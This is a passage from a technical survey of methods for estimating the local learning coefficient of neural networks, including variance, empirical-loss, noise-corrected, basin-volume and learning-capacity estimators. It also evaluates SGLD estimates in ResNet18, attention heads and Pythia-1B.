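Imai proves that the estimator is consistent for β = c/log n with any fixed c > 0, under the usual conditions of singular learning theory. Noise in the data makes it fluctuate half as much as the mean-loss estimator, or about 3 instead of 6 for λ = 1,000 and a million examples. The choice of β still matters because at β = 1 the formula gives half of an older statistic called the effective number of parameters, which generally doesn't converge to λ in singular models.

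In one test, Imai fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to data from a single normal distribution, for which λ = 0.75. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulations, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Estimator | β₂/β₁ | n = 50 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | – | 0.84 (0.14) | 0.76 (0.14) |
| Two chains | 1.1 | 0.84 (1.02) | 0.80 (0.89) |
| Two chains | 2 | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.78 (0.14) |
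| Two chains | 11 | 0.88 (0.11) | 0.78 (0.09) |
| One chain, reweighted | 1.1 | 1.54 (0.95) | 1.43 (0.83) |
| One chain, reweighted | 2 | 1.15 (0.15) | 1.03 (0.13) |
| One chain, reweighted | 11 | 0.93 (0.12) | 0.82 (0.10) |

The variance estimator had the lowest bias. Imai suggests that the approximation makes the reweighted estimates too high, but reweighting is exact apart from sampling error. At β₂ = 1.1β₁, it should give nearly the same estimate as the variance estimator on the same chain, but its standard deviation was six times larger. The two averages may have come from different chains, or the calculation may contain an error.

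Imai also averaged the variance estimator over 100 generated datasets for each of 15 reduced-rank regression problems. Every average was within 2.5 percent of the exact coefficient. This kind of averaging isn't possible for a network trained on one real dataset.

### What the variance costs in a large network

When λ is large, estimating it from the variance takes many more samples than estimating it from the mean. With N independent samples, the relative error is about √(2/N) for the variance and 1/√(λN) for the mean. For λ = 1,000, a relative error of 1 percent takes 20,000 samples with the variance and 10 with the mean.

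The variance estimate also magnifies sampling errors. If the sampler gives the wrong spread along a quadratic direction, so that the direction contributes f times the correct ½ to the mean-loss estimate, it contributes f² times the correct ½ to the variance estimate. For example, if the tether halves a direction's contribution to the mean-loss estimate, it reduces the contribution to the variance estimate to a quarter. In the chains for the largest deep linear networks, a direction with curvature 0.001 contributed 7 percent of its full amount to the mean-loss estimate and would contribute only 0.5 percent to the variance estimate.

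Too large a step has the opposite effect. Cai compared both approaches on the loss w₁²w₂² at ten times the chosen step size. The mean-loss estimate, with the exact minimum as the reference, was 0.52, while the noise-corrected variance estimate described below averaged 3.07 with a standard deviation of 4.9.

Using the variance instead of the mean doesn't make multiplicity easier to deal with. For w₁²w₂² at nβ = 72,400 and γ = 1, Cai's exact formula for the variance gives 0.42, which is about as far below the true learning coefficient of 0.5 as the estimate from the mean.

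At a checkpoint on a slope, the variance can be an improvement. If a nearby minimum is quadratic and the chain has time to settle around it, the variance gives the coefficient of that minimum, wherever the chain started. But if the loss is still falling, the trend adds to the variance. A steady drop of only 0.001 over the retained samples raises the estimate by about 440 at nβ = 72,400. On a pure slope, as we saw, the estimate is large and positive even though there is no minimum to measure.

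### The empirical-loss estimator

*Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) replaces the reference loss with another quantity that we can compute from samples. Its formula is

λ̂ = (WBIC − nT_n) / log n.

Here T_n is Watanabe's empirical loss. To compute it, we average the probability the model assigns to each training example over the ordinary posterior (β = 1), take the negative logarithm, and then average over the examples. L_n is instead the loss at a single parameter.

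The estimator is consistent because WBIC exceeds nL_n(w*) by about λ log n, while nT_n differs from nL_n(w*) by an amount that doesn't grow with n. Subtracting nT_n from WBIC and dividing by log n therefore gives approximately λ. At ordinary minima, the approximation is better than this suggests if the model can represent the truth, because fitting noise lowers both nT_n and WBIC by about d/2 on average, and the two shifts cancel.

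The paper presents the estimator as needing no tuning of β, because the formula fixes both temperatures. Watanabe's and Imai's estimators leave constants for the user to choose. In the paper's simulations, the new estimator's results varied less than the older estimators' results. But the new estimator needs samples from two posteriors, while Imai's uses one.

Fixed temperatures are less attractive for neural networks, where researchers often lower nβ to make SGLD work at all. At β = 1, nβ equals n, which for a million examples is about 14 times its value at β = 1/log n, so batch noise becomes a more serious problem. We would also have to record the probability of each training example at every retained sample, not just the batch losses from the SGLD steps.

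### Correcting for minibatch noise

Batch losses are a serious problem for the variance estimator. Their random errors average out in a mean, but always increase a variance. If L̂ is the loss on a random batch at a sampled parameter w, then

Var(L̂) = Var(L_n(w)) + E[variance of L̂ at fixed w].

The estimator multiplies both terms by (nβ)². If the losses of individual examples have a standard deviation of 1, batches of 500 add about 10 million to the estimate at nβ = 72,400. Longer chains don't reduce this error.

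Cai's correction measures the second term and subtracts it. At each retained parameter w_t, we draw N fresh batches and compute N losses. Let L̄_t be their mean and s_t² their sample variance. Since w_t is the same for all N losses, s_t² contains only batch noise, and the noise left in L̄_t has variance of about s_t²/N. The corrected estimate is

λ̂ = (nβ)²·[variance of L̄_t along the chain − average of s_t²/N].

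Cai proves that, for any given path of the chain, the expected value of this estimate equals the estimate computed from the variance of the noiseless losses. The proof doesn't require the chain to have equilibrated or the noise level to be the same at every parameter. The evaluation batches must be independent of the batches used for the SGLD steps, so we can't reuse the losses from those steps.

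Cai first tested the correction on two small losses with artificial noise of standard deviation 0.002, using nβ = 10,000 and 64 evaluations per state. The noise should add 10⁸ × 0.002²/64 = 6.25.

| Loss | Uncorrected | Corrected | Calculated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 6.83 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| w₁²w₂² | 6.68 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The target for w² includes the error from the finite step size, but the target for w₁²w₂² omits it because no closed formula exists. Both corrected estimates are close to their targets. With only two evaluations per state, the estimate for w₁²w₂² rose to 1.83, partly because Cai replaced negative results with zero in these tests.

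Cai then applied the method to the five MNIST networks, with nβ again at 10,000. At the main tether width, the averages were:

| Epoch | Uncorrected | Share due to batch noise | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,084 | 55.1% | 1,385 |
| 40 | 801 | 77.5% | 180 |
| 100 | 559 | 59.2% | 228 |

The uncorrected estimate fell throughout. In all five networks, the corrected estimate reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose. The same fall and rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and tether width. The correction changed the apparent direction of the curve, although at the loosest tether the uncorrected average also rose after epoch 40.

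The slope of the loss accounts for much of the rebound. When Cai subtracted the change in loss predicted from the gradient at each checkpoint, the estimate rose between epochs 40 and 100 in only 3 of the 20 combinations. Cai treats this subtraction only as a diagnostic, because the slope and the rest of the loss vary together along the chain.

The correction improves only the measurement of the loss. It does not reduce any of the errors in the distribution of the samples, including those caused by step size, batch noise in the gradients, short chains and the tether.

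It also removes only the average effect of evaluation noise, so random error remains. Cai used 512 batches of 64 images per state, or 32,768 evaluations. The training set has 60,000 images, so computing the loss on all of it would have taken less than twice as many evaluations and left no noise to correct. With a million examples, nβ = 72,400 and a standard deviation of 1 per example, 32,768 evaluations per state would still add a noise term of about 160,000. After subtracting the average of this term, an estimate from 5,000 independent states would still have a random error of about 3,200.

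### Measuring the volume directly

The coefficient describes how a volume shrinks, so we could also measure the volume itself. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, do this without a Markov chain. They choose a random direction from the trained parameter w* and search along it for the distance r at which a cost function reaches a chosen threshold. For d parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of r^d over all directions. This volume includes only the points we can reach from w* in a straight line without exceeding the threshold.

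The average of r^d is unbiased, but with a realistic number of directions it is almost always far too small. A few directions with very large r dominate the average, and random sampling nearly always misses them. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with half its semi-axes of length 1 and half of length 100. In a random direction, the distance from the center to the edge is about 1.4. A ball with the same volume has radius 10, so a typical estimate is too small by a factor of about 10^850,000.

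Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by choosing flatter directions more often and correcting for this in the average. They identify these directions from the squared-gradient averages that Adam stores during training. An unbiased estimate of a positive quantity is unlikely to be much too large, so they treat higher results as more accurate. On a small network, choosing directions with the diagonal of the Hessian helped a lot, but using the full Hessian surprisingly helped very little.

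The cost they use is mostly the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained network's predictions, which is always lowest at the trained weights. They also weight the volume by the initialization distribution, because moving the parameters in some directions has no effect and would otherwise make the volume infinite. The result is the probability that a randomly initialized network behaves like the trained one. For Pythia-31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability as one in 10^(3.6×10⁸), with a cost threshold of 0.01.

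The volume shrank as Pythia-31M trained. It was also smaller for an image classifier trained to generalize badly than for a normally trained one. Both results fit the idea that a smaller volume means a more complex network. However, Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

In principle, the slope of the log volume against the log threshold gives a learning coefficient. For Pythia-31M, this slope was consistent with d/2, the value for an ordinary minimum, whereas SGLD estimates are far lower. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from their cost function or from weighting by the initial distribution.

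The small number of directions could also explain the measured slope. A random direction mixes all the parameters, so it nearly always has some curvature, and r is then proportional to the square root of the threshold. Every such direction gives a slope of d/2, even if the minimum has many flat directions. For example, the correct exponent for the loss w₁² in two dimensions is ½, and it comes from the rare directions that are almost parallel to the flat axis. The measured slope is therefore weak evidence about degeneracy.

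Scherlis and Belrose propose checking their volume estimates against a slower calculation, which uses SGLD chains at a series of temperatures. Their own method needs far less computation and typically uses 100 random directions per network.

### Learning capacity

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, start from the same second derivative as Imai but treat the number of examples as the inverse temperature. They define the learning capacity as

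C(n) = n²·d²/dn² log Z(n).

Adding one example to the dataset changes −log Z by the loss of the Bayesian prediction on that example. The first derivative of −log Z is therefore approximately the expected test loss U(n), and

C(n) = −n²·dU/dn.

For large n, singular learning theory predicts that the test loss exceeds its limit by about λ/n, where λ is the global learning coefficient. Substituting this into the formula gives C = λ. So we can in principle estimate λ by training on datasets of different sizes and measuring how fast the test loss falls.

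Chen and colleagues used roughly 15 dataset sizes and trained 100 networks at each, varying the data and the random initialization. They then fitted a smooth curve, because taking differences between noisy losses amplifies the errors. With 50,000 examples they found:

| Network | Dataset | Parameters | Learning capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST, odd or even digits | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 |
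| Fully connected | MNIST, odd or even digits | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 |
| All-convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |

All the values are below 2 percent of the parameter count. The large uncertainties are understandable because the test loss changes so little with dataset size. If C is 231, doubling the dataset from 25,000 to 50,000 examples lowers the test loss by only about 0.005, which is half the reported uncertainty of 0.01 in LeNet's test loss.

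A good fit is not enough to identify C with λ. The theory concerns Bayesian predictions averaged over the posterior, while Chen and colleagues average the losses of separately trained networks. The gap between the test loss and its limit must also shrink as 1/n. If the gap shrank as 1/√n, C would grow as √n instead of leveling off. The measured capacity leveled off for many networks, but not for the all-convolutional network or an LSTM language model.

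They also tried SGLD, adding examples to the dataset while the chain ran. This needed far less computation but gave much higher values. They suspect that SGLD's samples spread more widely than ordinary training solutions. Their SGLD formula also replaces the log loss with one minus the model's predicted probability of the right answer, which is accurate only when that probability is close to 1.

Learning capacity is a property of an architecture, a dataset and a training method together, so we can't use it to assess one checkpoint or compare two minima of the same network. But measuring it doesn't require parameters or gradients, and Chen and colleagues also measured it for random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

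### Requirements and sources of error

| Estimator | What it needs | What biases it or adds noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | One chain and an accurate reference loss | Wrong reference loss, tether, step size, short chains |
| Two temperatures (Watanabe) | Two chains | The same sampling errors, with more random error |
| Reweighting (Watanabe) | One chain and accurate losses | A few samples dominate when λ is large |
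| Variance (Imai) | One long chain and accurate losses | Batch noise, trends in the loss, magnified sampling errors |
| Empirical loss (*Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*) | Samples at β = 1/log n and β = 1, with probabilities for every example | Noise in the data, and batch noise in the chain at β = 1 |
| Noise-corrected variance (Cai) | Many fresh batches at each retained state | Slopes and sampling errors, as for the variance, plus leftover random noise |
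| Basin volume (Scherlis and Belrose) | Random directions and a cost threshold | Missed long directions make the volume too small |
| Learning capacity (Chen and colleagues) | Many networks trained on datasets of different sizes | Noisy test losses, the choice of fitted curve, differences between training and posterior sampling |

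## Estimates in large networks

Nobody knows the true coefficient of a ResNet or a language model, so we can't check an estimate's accuracy directly. We can still check whether estimates are repeatable, whether the ranking of networks they produce is sensible, and how they change when we switch off part of the sampler. Researchers have mostly relied on the first two checks, but switching off the loss gradient has been more revealing.

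### Repeated training runs

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different optimizer settings, using five random seeds for each. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024 and the momentum from 0 to 0.9. They kept the sampler settings fixed within each set of experiments and removed the few failed runs by hand. Networks trained with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs.

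The lower estimates may partly reflect lower curvature. Gradient descent with learning rate η can't settle in a direction with curvature above 2/η, because each step would overshoot the minimum and land farther from it. This limit is 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and 10 for 0.2, so high learning rates favour flatter minima. If the smaller curvatures shrink along with the largest ones, the estimates from these short chains can fall even if λ stays the same, as we saw earlier.

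In another experiment, Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on MNIST, using either ordinary stochastic gradient descent or entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to lower the free energy around the solution. They predicted beforehand that entropy-SGD would find more degenerate minima, and over 80 runs with each optimizer, the estimates for its minima were lower. But the free energy also depends on curvature, so this result doesn't separate degeneracy from flatness either.

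The estimates for a 3.3-million-parameter transformer varied little over ten training runs. The values are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still be biased, because a bias shared by all ten runs would not make the estimates vary.

### Single attention heads

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate the coefficient of one part of a network at a time. They split the trained parameters into the weights v* of the chosen component and all the other weights u*. They then hold u* fixed and sample v from a density proportional to

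exp(−nβL_n(u*, v) − (γ/2)‖v − v*‖²).

The sampler computes the usual SGLD step but applies it only to the component's weights. The rest of the estimator stays the same. In his conversation with Filan, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland describes a second refinement, evaluating the loss on a different dataset. For example, we can estimate a head's coefficient on computer code instead of ordinary text.

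Wang and colleagues applied both refinements to a two-layer transformer with only attention layers. Heads that did similar things had similar estimates over the course of training. In the second layer, heads with higher estimates tended to have memorized more multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps. Heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction, had lower estimates. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

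The two induction heads had almost identical estimates at the end of training, but on code, one was much higher. The researchers predicted that this head specialized in patterns common in code. They tested this by disabling each head and checking which of the model's predictions worsened most. For this head, those examples involved more punctuation and special characters. This is better evidence than repeatability, because a separate method confirmed what the estimates had suggested.

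Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their estimates of the local learning coefficient are accurate in transformers, but they have reason to believe the estimates are in the correct order. Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests on deep linear networks lend this some support, since samplers there often ordered networks correctly even when the estimated values were wrong.

The coefficients of the parts don't add up to the coefficient of the whole. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* gives two examples. If the loss is (u + v)², each weight has a coefficient of 1/2 on its own, and the two together also have a coefficient of 1/2, because a change in one can cancel a change in the other. If the loss is u²v², each weight on its own has a coefficient of zero at the origin, because the loss stays at zero when the other weight is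 fixed at zero, but the two together have a coefficient of 1/2. A head may therefore have a low coefficient because another head can perform the same function.

### Models with billions of parameters

Most estimates for networks with more than 100 million parameters have used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Chen and Murfet worked with Pythia-6.9B, and Urdshals and colleagues estimated coefficients for Pythia models up to that size. Urdshals and colleagues compared the estimates with how much they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with larger estimates were harder to compress. When they compressed by rounding the weights, the number of bits needed rose linearly with the estimate over much of training. They consider this an independent check on the estimates.

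Curvature could explain much of this agreement too. Rounding each weight to a grid with spacing s adds an error with variance of about s²/12, which raises the loss by about s²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. Under strong localization, the LLC estimate is also proportional to this trace. The number of bits would then grow with the logarithm of the estimate. The volume law predicts linear growth instead, but the two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

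*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* also cites work that applied the LLC or closely related methods to a reward model with 9 billion parameters.

### Testing the sampler on Pythia-1B

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* contains the most thorough test of the sampler at this scale. It follows Pythia-1B through all 154 released checkpoints on a single task, predicting the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets. The model has 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks). By disabling components and altering their outputs, the researchers identified 26 that carry out the task. They could then compare the sampler's estimates with a mechanism they had found by other means.

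They first ran SGLD on every component, every layer and the full model, at every checkpoint and for two versions of the task. This gave almost 50,000 estimates, each from two chains. The inverse temperature was low, with nβ = 1.77. For a single head, they used ε = 2.5×10⁻⁵ and γ = 0.012.

At four checkpoints, they reran the chains for five components and the full model, with several changes. One control removed the loss gradient but kept the same random noise, another used a very strong tether, and a third used more standard settings. The table gives the median distance the weights moved, relative to the typical weight in the same matrix, and the full model's loss on closing brackets at the last checkpoint.

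| Chain | Movement relative to typical weight | Loss of full model |
|---|---|---|
| None (the trained model) | 0 | 1.38 |
| Original settings | 4.76 | 10.56 |
| Original settings without the loss gradient | – | 11.59 |
| γ = 10⁶, ε = 10⁻⁷ | 0.078 | 1.41 |
| γ = 100, nβ = 636, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0.81 |

Uniform guessing gives a loss of 10.83, so the original chains had effectively destroyed the model. The loss-gradient step was typically only about 10⁻⁵ as long as the noise. Without the gradient, the loss rose by 10.2 instead of 9.2, so most of the rise came from a random walk independent of the loss. As we calculated earlier, the tether was too weak to matter, so the length of the chains limited how far this walk went.

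Such a small gradient still had an effect because the noise is spread over a billion directions in the full model, while the gradient points in one. At the median ratio, the gradient step would be about 30 percent as large as the noise along the gradient's direction, and successive gradients can add up if they point the same way.

The standard settings caused a different problem. At nβ = 636, the gradient was strong enough to train the model on the bracket task, so the loss fell even though the weights had moved by about three times their typical size. The estimates were negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases. Their median was −172 at this nβ and −544 at nβ = 1,700. Keeping the movement to 5 percent of the typical weight would take a γ of about 700,000, and the samples would then reflect only the tether, as described earlier.

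### What these chains measure

If the SGLD chain moves from every checkpoint to weights where the model performs very badly, the samples' average loss is nearly the same across checkpoints. Subtracting each checkpoint's loss from that average then just gives the training loss curve upside down.

The researchers tested this explanation for the full model. Over the 154 checkpoints, the estimate had a correlation of about 0.99 with the negative of the checkpoint's loss in both versions of the task. Assuming that the samples' loss was constant explained 86 and 92 percent of the variation in the estimate in the two versions. From step 2,000 onwards, it explained only 18 and 49 percent, so the later estimates also contain information beyond the checkpoint's loss.

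The low nβ also limits the estimate. The sampler averages the loss over all positions, but only about a third of them count toward the task. A loss of 10.56 on those positions therefore gives an estimate of about 5.5 for the full model, while uniform guessing would give 5.6. We can't tell from these values whether the coefficient of a billion-parameter model is in the thousands or the millions.

The researchers interpret the estimates as measures of how much the loss rises after a random walk of a certain length (a finite perturbation), not as local learning coefficients. The chains had not equilibrated. The loss was still rising during the last 60 steps in about 90 percent of the single-component runs they checked. Averaging only these last steps typically increased the estimates by a factor of 1.9 but hardly changed the ranking of the components.

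The estimates for single components still tracked learning to some extent. The researchers trained a probe, a simple linear readout, to recover the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket from the model's activations. Over training, the estimates had a median rank correlation of 0.75 with the probe's accuracy. Adjusting for the checkpoint's loss, the size of the weights and the training step reduced this to 0.46. For changes between adjacent checkpoints, the correlation was only 0.02, so the estimates followed the slow trend but not the timing of individual changes.

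The researchers attribute part of the signal to how much faster than a quadratic the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. This quantity follows a trend shared by the whole model, so it is little evidence of what a particular component does.

### Estimates from equilibrated chains

At the final checkpoint, the researchers also used a different sampler, the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson method. Let u be the displacement of a component's weights, measured in units of the typical weight in each matrix. The tether is a Gaussian prior with standard deviation r = 0.1 for each coordinate. The sampler proposes

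u′ = √(1 − a²)·u + a·r·ξ,

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise and a = 0.9. This mixture leaves the prior unchanged, so the sampler only has to correct for the loss. It accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, exp(−τ·(K(u′) − K(u)))),

where τ = 1,000 takes the place of nβ and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained model's predictions. Every evaluation uses the whole dataset, so there is no batch noise, and the acceptance test removes the error due to finite steps.

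The researchers ran four chains for each component, on artificial bracket strings and on brackets in natural text. All 288 estimates passed the convergence tests. On the artificial strings, disabling components with higher estimates generally had a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text, where the researchers had not identified the mechanism, the correlation was 0.16.

Convergence was relatively easy because the loss had little influence on the samples. In tests on 18 components, doubling τ roughly doubled the estimates, as happens when the prior determines where the samples go. Ranking the components by estimate also gave almost the same order as ranking them by the trace of their curvature matrix, with a correlation of 0.997. These chains sample the correct distribution, but at this temperature the estimate essentially measures flatness.

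The researchers avoided this problem by calculating the estimate from the curvatures, without a sampler. If K is quadratic, the earlier shrinkage formula gives the exact estimate, with τ in place of nβ and 1/r² in place of γ, so the estimate depends only on the curvatures and τr². They approximated the distribution of the curvatures for every component at every checkpoint with the Lanczos method, which needs only matrix-vector products. In the cases they checked, corrections for the non-quadratic part of K were usually well below 1 percent as long as the weights stayed close enough to preserve the model's predictions.

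Even without sampling error, the estimate never levelled off as τr² increased, so there was no plateau from which to read a learning coefficient. It grew roughly as (τr²)^0.6 for τr² between 10⁴ and 10⁶, and even faster from there up to 10⁸, as more of the nearly flat directions began to contribute.

### Relative and absolute values

Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calibrate their ResNet18 estimates, but argue that relative values are still useful for comparing models in a shared context. Such comparisons work if the bias multiplies every estimate by about the same factor. We have seen that shared sampler settings don't guarantee a common factor, and the Pythia-1B curvatures show how much the bias can vary.

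For small τr², the estimate is τr² times half the trace. As τr² grows, the estimate falls further below this value. The table gives the median ratio between the estimate and this value at steps 8,000 and 143,000. The last two columns show how much the estimate would change for a component with these ratios if its trace doubled or rose by half between those steps.

| τr² | Ratio at step 8,000 | Ratio at step 143,000 | Change if the trace doubles | Change if the trace rises by half |
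|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 0.934 | 0.866 | +85% | +39% |
| 10⁴ | 0.437 | 0.279 | +28% | −4% |
| 10⁶ | 0.082 | 0.043 | +5% | −21% |

Each row uses identical settings at both checkpoints, but whether the estimate rises or falls between them can depend on which settings we choose. In most of the components with listed values, the trace at least doubled between these checkpoints, so estimates from different settings would usually differ in the size of the rise.

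The order of the components also depends on how we measure displacement. The researchers repeated the equilibrium estimates with a prior that let every weight move by the same absolute amount, instead of an amount relative to its matrix. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.72 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The true coefficients don't depend on the choice of units, so at least one of these rankings must be wrong. Halving or doubling the radius or the inverse temperature hardly changed the order, but this is expected when every estimate is nearly proportional to τr².

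A claim about relative values is more convincing if it holds at several temperatures and chain lengths, and if another method confirms it, as with the induction head that specialized in code.

### Tracking the formation of circuits

Researchers often take a change in the estimate as a sign that a circuit (a group of components that carry out a computation together) has formed. To test this, we need to compare against training runs in which no circuit forms. If the estimate changes just as much in those runs, a change is weak evidence that a circuit has formed. We also need several random seeds, because the same setup may not produce the same circuit every time.

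*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* examines whether the geometry of each component in Pythia-1B follows that component's own role or only the general course of training. It compares changes in each component's curvature trace with changes in the effect of disabling it. After adjusting for the model's loss, weight size and training step, the median rank correlation between adjacent checkpoints was 0.51. Replacing the component's own effect with the median effect over all components gave 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend shared across the model.

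The estimate at τr² = 10⁶ was more specific to each component. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with the component's own effect and at 0.13 with the median effect. However, it worked poorly for the 26 circuit components, which mattered most to the task. The correlation was 0.09 for these components and 0.47 for the others.

According to the paper, a circuit component becomes more important mainly because the loss gets steeper in directions that the data already constrain. This increases the trace but hardly affects the estimate at high τr², where each of these directions already contributes almost its full ½. Even a sampler that measured the learning coefficient perfectly would therefore miss this growth in importance. The results come from one model and one artificial task, so other circuits may develop differently.
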